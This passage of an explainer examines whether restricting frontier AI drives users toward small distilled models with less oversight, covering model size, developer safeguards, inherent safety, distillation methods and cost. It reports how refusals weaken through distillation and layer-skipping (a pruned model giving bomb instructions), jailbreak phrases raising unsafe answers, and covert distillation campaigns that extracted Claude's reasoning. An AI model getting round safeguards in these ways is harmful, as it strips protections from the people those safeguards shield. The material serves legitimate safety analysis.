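# The shift toward small distilled AI models with little oversight

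## What small models are and what oversight they can lose

The shift toward small distilled AI models with little oversight is a possible side effect of restricting the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Frontier models run mostly on commercial services, where a company can block requests, keep records and close accounts. If laws or company rules make these models harder to get, some developers and users may turn to small models that run on a phone, a laptop, a private server or a hosting company's machines, where fewer of these measures apply. Many small models are made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

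Puri (2026) argues in *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the American research institute RAND, that protections built around models that need a lot of computing power leave serious gaps for models that need little. Policy Horizons Canada warns in *AI could become “lighter” and run on commonly held devices*, a Canadian government foresight note, that small local models may lack safety measures and spread without any authority knowing. An obvious objection is that small models can do less harm because they are less capable.

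### Size, memory and training compute

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its parameters are the numbers inside the function, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. A model's size is its number of parameters. Policy Horizons Canada gives a range from millions or fewer to more than 400 billion, but larger models have since been released. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has about 1 trillion, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Puri classes models below 30 billion parameters as small because they increasingly run on cheap hardware. Product names are a poor guide to whether a model is small by this measure, since Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, about nine times Puri's limit.

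Whether a model fits on a machine depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits each one takes up. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes), 31 billion parameters take up about 62 GB, and Google gives 69.9 GB, including overhead, for the 31-billion-parameter model in its Gemma 4 family. Quantisation, which stores the same parameters with fewer bits, reduces that to 17.5 GB at 4 bits, small enough for a good consumer graphics card. The smallest Gemma 4 model needs about 1.1 GB in its phone version. Lower precision generally reduces capability somewhat, and long conversations need memory beyond these figures.

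Some models use only a portion of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). One Gemma 4 model has 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion at a time. It still has to hold all 26 billion in memory, so whether it can run on a laptop depends on the total.

Training compute is a separate quantity: the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is

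training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

so a developer who trains a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens spends about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets its mark for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵, roughly fourteen times higher. The same developer could raise the figure by using more text, without making the model any bigger.

Neither number measures capability. Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in early 2024, performs about as well as GPT-3.5 from late 2022, which Policy Horizons Canada lists at 175 billion parameters. Puri looked at more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard and found that the model size needed to average 35% across six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to the benchmarks, which would make the real gain smaller.

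### Size, public weights and place of running

"Weights" is another word for parameters. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. A model can be run by its developer, a third-party host (a company that sells access to a model it did not develop) or the user. "Small", "open" and "local" mean different things, but people often confuse them.

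*OpenAI Ships GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano*, a newsletter issue, describes GPT-5.4 mini and nano as distilled variants of a larger OpenAI model. Their parameter counts are not public, so calling them small is a guess based on their names and their place in OpenAI's range. Switching from a larger model to one of these on OpenAI's own service does not reduce oversight, because every request still goes to OpenAI, which can log it and close the customer's account.

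Inkling is the reverse case, a huge model whose full weights are public. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines runs it on Tinker, the company's platform for customising models. Hugging Face, a site for sharing and hosting models, offers one-click deployment of Inkling-Small. A company with enough hardware can also run either model privately, and so leave the developer's oversight without using a small model. Much of the research on lost safeguards concerns large open models of this kind, so it applies only partly to small ones.

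Models with closed weights can also run outside the developer's own servers. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as from Anthropic. Google's Gemini Nano runs on Android phones, although Google does not publish the weights for download.

Some small models are open and run on local devices. According to Google's *Gemma 4* announcement, the family's two smallest models run completely offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. Thinking Machines released an open laptop model in November 2026, which Constantin (2026) covers in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*. Two other companies, PrismML and Sarvam, shipped models for a laptop or a single chip that same week, according to PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep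 Sensitive Data In-House*.

| | Developer's own service | Third-party host | User's own machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, closed | Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock | None of the November 2026 frontier releases |
| Large, open | Inkling on Tinker | Inkling-Small on Hugging Face | Inkling on a company's own servers |
| Small, closed | GPT-5.4 mini from OpenAI (size not public) | GPT-5.4 mini on Microsoft's cloud (size not public) | Gemini Nano on an Android phone |
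| Small, open | Gemma 4 26B in Google AI Studio | Gemma 4 12B from any host that offers it | Inkling 2 Mini on a laptop |

The label "large" in the top row is also an inference, based on price and performance, because Anthropic does not disclose parameter counts. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, lists their parameter counts as undisclosed.

### What a developer can do on its own service

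OpenAI says it uses a layered approach in which it trains the model to refuse some requests, screens traffic with classifiers, and later detects and disrupts misuse. Across the industry, frontier developers have about six measures available to them.

- It can train the model to refuse. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and also turns down fewer harmless ones.
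- It can filter what goes in and what comes out, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). When a prompt to Claude Fable 5 sets off the classifiers for biology, chemistry or cyber security, a weaker model answers in its place, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic put this at under 5% of sessions. Filters catch honest users too: TecAdmin relays Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than the version before it.
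- It can check who the customer is, and give some customers more than others. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cyber and biology safeguards, and Anthropic sells it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. OpenAI gave Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers that included the US government, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- It can log use. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its new models for 30 days, overriding contracts that had promised some customers no retention at all, as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported. By September it was offering businesses new safeguards which, it says, protect data as well as zero retention would and still let it police malicious use; the report is Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and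 safeguards* (2026).
- It can suspend accounts. Puri mentions several that OpenAI shut because their holders were using its models for cyberattacks, and OpenAI (2025) lists public reports on enforcement and on threat intelligence among its safety work.
- It can correct the model or withdraw it. A fix on the developer's servers reaches every customer there at once. The developer also chooses when a model goes out of service; for Fable 5.2, Anthropic promises only that this won't come before 9 November 2027.

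Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they remain when the weights are copied. The other five require someone to run the model as a service, and that may not be the developer. NVIDIA, which offers Inkling to other companies, asks those who build on it to add their own content filtering, rate limits, monitoring and moderation. Some hosts do very little of this. Policy Horizons Canada gives the example of Venice AI, a web service built from open-source models, which advertises itself as "private and permissionless" and has few or no guardrails. When a model runs on a user's own laptop, only the user can add these protections.

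### Inherent safety

Chemical engineers have argued for half a century about whether to control a hazard or to have less of it. On 1 June 1974 an explosion wrecked the Nypro works at Flixborough in England, killing 28 workers and injuring 36 more on the site, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator. Two months earlier, staff had found a crack in one of the plant's reactors, removed that reactor and connected the neighbouring ones with a bypass pipe. They had done only limited calculations and had not pressure-tested the new pipework. The bypass ruptured and released a large quantity of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, which formed a cloud and caught fire.

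Murphy and Ackroyd's *Flixborough 50 Years On* identifies the bad pipework as the principal cause. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, was more interested in why there had been so much to leak. The process converted only a little of its raw material on each pass, so the plant had to keep recirculating the rest and always held a great deal of hot liquid under pressure. A more efficient process would have held less, so a leak from any cause would have done less damage. Kletz made this argument in a 1978 article, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", whose history Flavell-While recounts in *Trevor Kletz*. The approach became known as inherent safety. It means using less of the dangerous material, using a milder one, or keeping it under gentler conditions before considering protective equipment.

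Kletz's later paper, *Inherently Safer Plants*, uses fire to distinguish inherent safety from active and passive protection. A water spray is active because someone or something has to turn it on, and the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive because it doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A plant whose material doesn't burn is inherently safer because it doesn't rely on fire protection that can fail.

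In the comparison with AI, a model's capability corresponds to the chemical inventory. A filter on requests is like the water spray, because it works only while somebody runs it. Trained refusals are more like the insulation, because they come with the model, but a person who holds the weights can try to remove them. The safety tests of Inkling that NVIDIA describes included versions with the refusals suppressed. A model without the knowledge or skill to help with an attack is like a plant with very little cyclohexane in it, because no prompt can draw out an ability the model doesn't have.

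An engineer can weigh the cyclohexane in a tank, but parameter count is a much looser measure of a model's capabilities, as Phi-3 showed. The comparison between tanks and models therefore holds for models that are less capable, whatever their size.

Kletz wrote that such designs are "not a recipe for absolute and complete safety". Murphy and Ackroyd add that a choice which lowers one risk often raises another. For instance, a solvent with a lower boiling point can act as a barrier against a runaway reaction, but it gives off more vapour and may catch fire more easily. Such risk shifting is also the worry with small models, because a rule that reduces risk at the frontier might raise it somewhere with fewer controls.

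### The claim as a chain

Spelled out, the claim has four links.

1. Restriction causes switching. When frontier models become harder to get, more expensive or more intrusive to use, some people who would have used them use something else.
2. The switching goes to small models. It could also go to a competitor's frontier model or to a large open one such as Inkling, and some people might just drop the task.
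3. Oversight falls. The small models run where there is less filtering, logging and enforcement than on the service people left. A move to GPT-5.4 mini on OpenAI's own service would not count.
4. The harm from lost oversight exceeds the gain from lower capability.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold. On the first, Puri suggests that OpenAI's account closures make small offline systems more attractive to people with bad intentions. This is a point about incentives, not a count of people who have moved to them.

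The fourth link is a comparison of two products. Suppose someone who wants to misuse a frontier model gets past its safeguards with probability *p*<sub>F</sub> and then does damage *d*<sub>F</sub>, and that the same quantities for a small model are *p*<sub>S</sub> and *d*<sub>S</sub>. For that person, the move makes matters worse if

*p*<sub>S</sub> × *d*<sub>S</sub> > *p*<sub>F</sub> × *d*<sub>F</sub>

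In a hypothetical case where the frontier developer stops nine in ten attempts and nothing stops attempts on a laptop, *p* rises tenfold. The move is then harmful overall if the small model allows more than a tenth of the damage. The result could easily differ by type of misuse, since writing a fraudulent e-mail takes little capability and finding unknown flaws in a web browser takes a lot. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI restricts to approved security customers, found 81 serious unknown flaws in Firefox during testing.

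The opposing argument, which applies Kletz's to AI, is that small models are safer because they can do less, and that people who switch to them avoid most of the hazard. Its defenders can point to measured gaps in ability. In October 2026 the American company Liquid AI released LFM3-1.7B, a model of 1.7 billion parameters that takes up about 1 GB at 4 bits and runs on a phone. ASCII.jp's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表* gives the company's own figures, which compare it with Qwen3.5-9B, a model about five times its size but still small. LFM3-1.7B scored 63.4 to the larger model's 80.4 on a test of very hard questions, and 65.6 to 87.1 on finding information in long texts. It scored higher, 71.4 to 62.8, on calling outside software tools correctly, the skill it was designed for.

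## How a large model is turned into a small one

A large model can be turned into a small one by distillation, quantisation or pruning, which removes parts of the model. Quantisation and pruning require the large model's weights, but distillation requires only its outputs, so a customer with an ordinary account can distil a closed model whether or not its developer agrees.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

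*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) starts from the idea that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are informative. A network that sorts pictures might give a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a many times smaller chance of being a carrot. The correct label, "BMW", doesn't include this information. A student trained on all the teacher's probabilities can learn which things resemble each other as well as which answer is right.

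The difficulty is that a good teacher is usually so confident that its other probabilities are close to zero and barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened them. A network first computes a score for each possible answer, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

*q*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub> / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub> / *T*)

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the logit for answer *i*, *q*<sub>i</sub> is its probability, and the sum runs over all possible answers *j*. *T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose three answers have logits of 5, 2 and 0. At *T* = 1 their probabilities are about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At *T* = 5 they are about 52%, 29% and 19%. The order is the same, but the second and third answers now have enough probability to affect the student.

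Training then reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the student's probabilities are from the ones it should give:

*L* = (1 − *α*) × *T*² × *H*(*p*, *q*) + *α* × *H*(*y*, *q*′)

- *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities at temperature *T*, and *q* for the student's at the same temperature.
- *y* is the correct answer (probability 1 for the right one, 0 for the rest), and *q*′ stands for the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1.
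- *H* is the cross-entropy. *H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> log *q*<sub>i</sub>, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.
- *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the correct answer counts. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a low weight on it.
- *T*² corrects for a side effect of softening. A higher temperature weakens the first term's pull on the student's parameters by a factor of roughly *T*², so at *T* = 5 the pull would be 25 times too weak.

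*Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that at a temperature of 1, the two terms are equivalent to a single term that trains the student towards a blend of the correct answer and the teacher's probabilities.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on pictures of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. After they corrected the student's bias against answering 3, which it had never seen, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for pictures of other digits, such as a 2 that looks a bit like a 3. A student can therefore learn something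 from its teacher that none of its training examples show, which matters for the safety issues discussed below.

In a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens that could come next, and the teacher produces a new set of probabilities at every position in the text.

### Learning from text the teacher writes

A company that distils its own model can use these probabilities and even the teacher's internal activations. Outsiders often see only the finished text, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They can still train a student on that text, with the usual loss for a language model:

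*L* = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log *q*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>t</sub> is the *t*-th token of the teacher's answer, and *q* is the probability the student gives that token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the same as training on human writing, except that the teacher produced the text. The training data no longer includes the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens.

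Reasoning traces make up for some of this loss. Many recent models write out their working before they answer, trying a method, checking it, and going back if it fails. A student trained only on final answers to mathematics problems gets a few tokens per problem, which don't show how the teacher reached the answer. The trace adds thousands of tokens, including the teacher's mistakes and corrections.

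DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave the best-known demonstration of distillation in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model of 671 billion parameters. The company used R1 to generate 800,000 samples and trained six existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families on them (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Four of the six have 14 billion parameters or fewer, which makes them small by Puri's limit of 30 billion. The scores below are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly on a single attempt.

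| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Maths (MATH-500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, the teacher (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
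| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o of May 2024, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 14-billion-parameter student has about 2% of R1's parameters and got 87% of its score on competition mathematics. On the mathematics tests, the smallest student beat the leading closed models of the time that don't write out their reasoning, as Guo and colleagues stress, but its results were weaker elsewhere. It scored 33.8% on the science questions, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, and got half of GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench. A way of working through a mathematics problem seems to fit into a very small model more easily than broad knowledge does.

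Guo and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason without a teacher. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It scored 47.0% on competition mathematics, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. Early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model produced no meaningful improvement. A later attempt, which started from a model specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3%, well below the 55.5% of the distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Training methods have changed since these results came out in early 2025, but at that time good small reasoning models depended on somebody having built a large one first.

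### Pruning and quantisation

Quantisation rounds a model's parameters without changing its structure. In a simple version, the software picks a step size for a group of parameters and stores each parameter as a whole number of steps. With 4 bits, there are only 16 possible values. If the step is 0.1, a parameter of 0.34 is stored as 3 steps, which the software later converts back to 0.3. Each error is small, but there are billions of them, so a good method chooses steps that limit their effect on the output.

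The memory that a model needs is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

so 8 billion parameters take 16 GB at 16 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits. The step sizes need some room as well. One 16-bit step size for every 64 parameters adds a quarter of a bit to each, which brings the 4 GB to 4.25 GB.

Pruning removes parameters. A developer can delete individual parameters that contribute little, but this saves memory only if the software can efficiently skip the gaps. Removing whole layers (the successive stages of computation that process the text) saves memory and time on any hardware. If an 8-billion-parameter model has 32 equal layers and loses eight of them, about 6 billion parameters remain, which take up 3 GB at 4 bits each. The pruned model usually needs further training to recover, and the original can serve as its teacher.

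Rounding doesn't shrink the biggest models nearly enough to fit in the memory of a phone or ordinary laptop. R1 would still take up about 335 GB at 4 bits. Its 14-billion-parameter student takes 7 GB at the same precision.

### What happens to refusals

Neither distillation nor pruning guarantees that the small model keeps the large model's trained refusals along with its other behaviour. A developer can compile hundreds of thousands of mathematics and programming samples that contain no refusals.

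DeepSeek gave R1, the teacher, a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers, using a scoring model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The students had no reinforcement learning, so any refusals must come from the models they were built from or from refusals among the R1 samples they were trained on.

The safety that R1 could pass on was also limited. DeepSeek tested it with 1,120 questions about subjects such as crime, self-harm and discrimination, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions on its own, and to 8.5% with the filter that DeepSeek runs on its service. When the testers added phrases meant to trick the model into complying, the figures were 85.9% without the filter and 4.3% with it. Most of the resistance to these tricks therefore came from the filter, which distillation doesn't copy into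 the student model.

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest before-and-after measurement for distillation. The researchers used two open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student from the same model family was trained on its answers. The researchers then gave teachers and students 100 harmful requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge the responses. The unaltered Llama teacher complied with 1% of the requests and its student with 2%. For Qwen, the figures were 4% and 6%. With only 100 requests, these differences are too small to mean much, so distillation from an unaltered teacher left the refusals more or less intact.

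König and colleagues then repeated the exercise, using the same harmless prompts, with teachers whose refusals they had deliberately weakened. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with. It omits the mildest setting, which hardly changed the teachers.

| Weakening of the teacher | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
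| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

They summarise this with a transfer ratio *τ*, the rise in the student's compliance divided by the rise in the teacher's:

*τ* = (student of weakened teacher − student of unaltered teacher) / (weakened teacher − unaltered teacher)

For the most weakened Qwen teacher this gives (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61, so the student picked up about three-fifths of the teacher's damage through harmless text. For Llama the ratio is 0.32. The Llama students held up well until their teacher was complying with nearly everything, while the Qwen students got worse step by step. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's refusal training is stronger, but they haven't tested this explanation.

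The effect resembles Hinton's student that learned the digit 3 without seeing one, but that student could learn from the teacher's probabilities. Here the information must be in the choice of words, where a person or program checking the data for harmful content would find nothing. König and colleagues therefore advise testing the finished student for safety even if its training data look clean.

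I expect this to matter most for companies distilling within one family of models, because earlier research that König and colleagues cite suggests that the hidden transfer may fail when teacher and student have different origins. R1's students started as Qwen and Llama models, so the finding may not apply to them. The experiment also did not reduce model size, since teachers and students all had 7 billion parameters.

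Researchers at the University of California, Riverside studied a form of pruning in which models skip some of their layers to save power on phones and in cars. In *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring* (Bernstein, 2025), the senior author, Amit Roy-Chowdhury, says some of the skipped layers turn out to be essential for preventing unsafe outputs. The team tested LLaVA 1.5, an open model that handles text and images. In one case, the shortened model responded to a harmless picture and a malicious question with detailed instructions for a bomb. The researchers then retrained the model so that its refusals no longer depended on particular layers, and it reliably refused dangerous questions with only a fraction of its layers in use. Bernstein's article, which the university published, includes no refusal rates, so it establishes that the problem and a remedy exist but not how common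 the problem is.

Rounding may do less harm, but the evidence is weak. König and colleagues kept the main weights of their students at 4 bits during training, and the students of unaltered teachers still refused at least 94% of the harmful requests. However, the study had no 16-bit students for comparison, and other quantisation methods may behave differently.

A small model can therefore retain safe behaviour, provided that the starting model refuses harmful requests and somebody tests the result and fixes it where necessary. A company that distils its own flagship has the means and a commercial reason to do this testing and repair. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes in-house distillation as routine among frontier developers, who use it to offer customers smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

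### Distillation without permission

The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence for an open model. The Forum also describes "adversarial distillation", which usually involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms. Its brief mentions methods such as asking a model for its reasoning, asking it to critique or grade other reasoning, and collecting its answers in bulk. These methods also have innocent uses, so adversarial use is hard to detect. The capabilities that attract copying include scientific reasoning and writing and running code over long tasks. The brief warns that a copy may keep strong coding skills but learn little or none of the original's safety training.

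In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and it too said that models made this way were unlikely to keep its safeguards. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, and Google's threat researchers described similar attempts on Gemini.

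A second round came in September with Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes distillation as one of seven kinds of harm. The per-company figures below are Anthropic's own counts of exchanges. The February figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*, and the September figures from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

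| Company | Disclosed in February 2026 | Disclosed in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not among those accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not among those accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

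The Alibaba case is the closest 2026 successor to the R1 case, but with a rival's model as the teacher. According to Infobae, the operators added a fixed instruction to every request so that Claude would reveal its reasoning, and Alibaba used the results to fine-tune its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. The traffic came from more than 3,500 accounts and peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day. The total number of exchanges is nearly 190 times the number of samples DeepSeek used for R1's students, although an exchange is not necessarily a usable training sample. Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Liquid AI compared its phone model with, belongs to one of these families, but the accusation is about whole families and doesn't establish that this model learned from Claude.

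Some of the traffic wasn't for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reported that over ten days Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot had told the customers where their requests were going, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

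It is unclear how far to trust these accounts, because Anthropic holds the logs and competes with the companies it accuses. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has also long supported export restrictions to slow Chinese AI. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, describes the accusation as part of a years-long debate over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins.

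Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the companies two days before Anthropic's September report. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six firms of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released both. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. They also include GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources. OpenAI publishes that model's weights under a permissive licence, so distilling it would be authorised under the Frontier Model Forum's definition.

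DeepSeek's explanation covers only the earlier suspicion that it had copied OpenAI, not what Anthropic says happened in 2026. Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the company did not include such material on purpose. That account covers only the base model's initial training. The agencies say DeepSeek ran an organised campaign to generate training data for its models, including R1. DeepSeek could have used such data at a later stage, so the two accounts don't contradict each other.

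The prediction about safeguards is also less certain than the accusers suggest. Neither Anthropic's February statement nor the Forum's brief supports it with refusal rates for a copied model. The accused companies do some safety training, as DeepSeek did with R1. DeepSeek reports that R1 averaged 85.9% on six public safety tests without its filter and 95.0% with it, compared with 94.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A copied model probably has whatever safeguards its new developer chose to give it. These may be weaker than the original's, and they may also serve different purposes. For example, The Decoder reports that DeepSeek collected answers from Claude that would comply with Chinese censorship.

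Most of the models in these disputes are large. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for instance, has about a trillion parameters. Once a large open-weight model has the capability, anyone can distil it into a smaller one in a second step, and the licence often permits this. DeepSeek did so itself when it made the R1 students. Anthropic's safeguards might then protect the first teacher but have no influence over the second, the open-weight model.

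Restrictions on frontier models can also slow distillation. Infobae reports that Zhipu first targeted the cyber capabilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found its defences harder to get past and switched to Opus 4.6, an older and weaker teacher also offered by Anthropic. If this happens often, limits on frontier models will hold back the next year's small models as well as giving people a reason to use them.

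## Why developers and users choose small models

Businesses mostly cite cost as their reason for using small models, followed by control over their data and dependence on suppliers. Restrictions on frontier models are another possible reason, but businesses rarely mention them, and complaints about refusals come mainly from hobbyists. Much of the evidence covers open-weight models of all sizes, so it better explains why companies leave expensive closed services than why they would choose a small model.

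### Price

Many tasks don't need a frontier model. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes an app-building platform, says that "frontier intelligence is priced for the hardest problems, and most agent work isn't hard." Dheeraj Pandey of DevRev, which sells customer-support software, told Gillin that open-weight models are almost as accurate as frontier models on business tasks, a claim based on a benchmark that DevRev wrote.

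If a small model is good enough, the buyer can either rent it from a host or buy a machine to run it on. The machine pays for itself when daily use exceeds

break-even tokens per day = daily fixed cost / (service price per token − electricity cost per token)

The example below takes its hardware figures from Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*. It makes these assumptions:

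- The model is Magistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters and generates 150 tokens per second on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card.
- The card costs $2,000, a 2025 price, and lasts two years, which comes to $2.74 a day. The buyer already owns the rest of the computer.
- The card draws 575 watts and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. A million tokens take about 1.85 hours to generate and use 16 cents of electricity. Reading a prompt takes less work than writing an answer, but the example charges the same for both.
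- The frontier alternative is Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the prices in Playtech's *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un*. With three input tokens for every output token, the average is $16 per million.
- Both models need the same number of tokens, and the small one does the job well enough.

The break-even point is then about 173,000 tokens a day, or fewer than 90 requests of 2,000 tokens each. It doubles if the card costs $4,000.

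Two other changes matter more. Somebody has to maintain the machine, and ten hours a month at $60 an hour costs far more than the card. The buyer could also rent a cheaper model. According to the consulting firm Capgemini, open-weight tokens cost on average 87% less than closed ones (Marchandon, *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*, Reuters, November 2026). Taking 87% off the Fable price gives $2.08 per million tokens.

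| Fixed costs | Break-even against Claude Fable 5.2 ($16) | Break-even against a hosted open model ($2.08) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card only | 173,000 tokens a day | 1.4 million tokens a day |
| Card and ten staff hours a month | 1.4 million tokens a day | 11.7 million tokens a day |

At 11.7 million tokens a day, the card would have to run almost 22 hours out of 24. Price alone therefore gives a business a strong reason to leave the frontier service but a much weaker one to run the replacement itself. Many businesses that switch to save money will probably use a third-party host, which can still filter and log requests.

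Pan and colleagues are more optimistic about owning the hardware. They find a graphics card running a model of 24 to 32 billion parameters pays for itself in 0.3 to 3 months. However, they assume the card runs at full capacity throughout every working day, leave out staff costs, and compare its cost only with that of using leading commercial models of 2025.

Hobbyists, who don't charge for their own time, also differ widely on whether running a model themselves saves money. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run their own models. One member had processed 8 billion tokens for $20 of electricity and estimated that the cheapest online service would have charged $400. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years to match the cost of using OpenAI's models. Many members liked that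 once they owned the hardware, another experiment cost almost nothing.

Switching models can also take weeks of engineering, which a saving of a few hundred dollars a month wouldn't justify. Playtech reports an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, in which 47% said their organisation had replaced the model inside a working application in the previous year. Of those organisations, 70% needed at least several weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found the change almost effortless. In 45% of cases, the new model did worse, or the company had to rebuild part of the application or go back to the old model.

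### Response time and working offline

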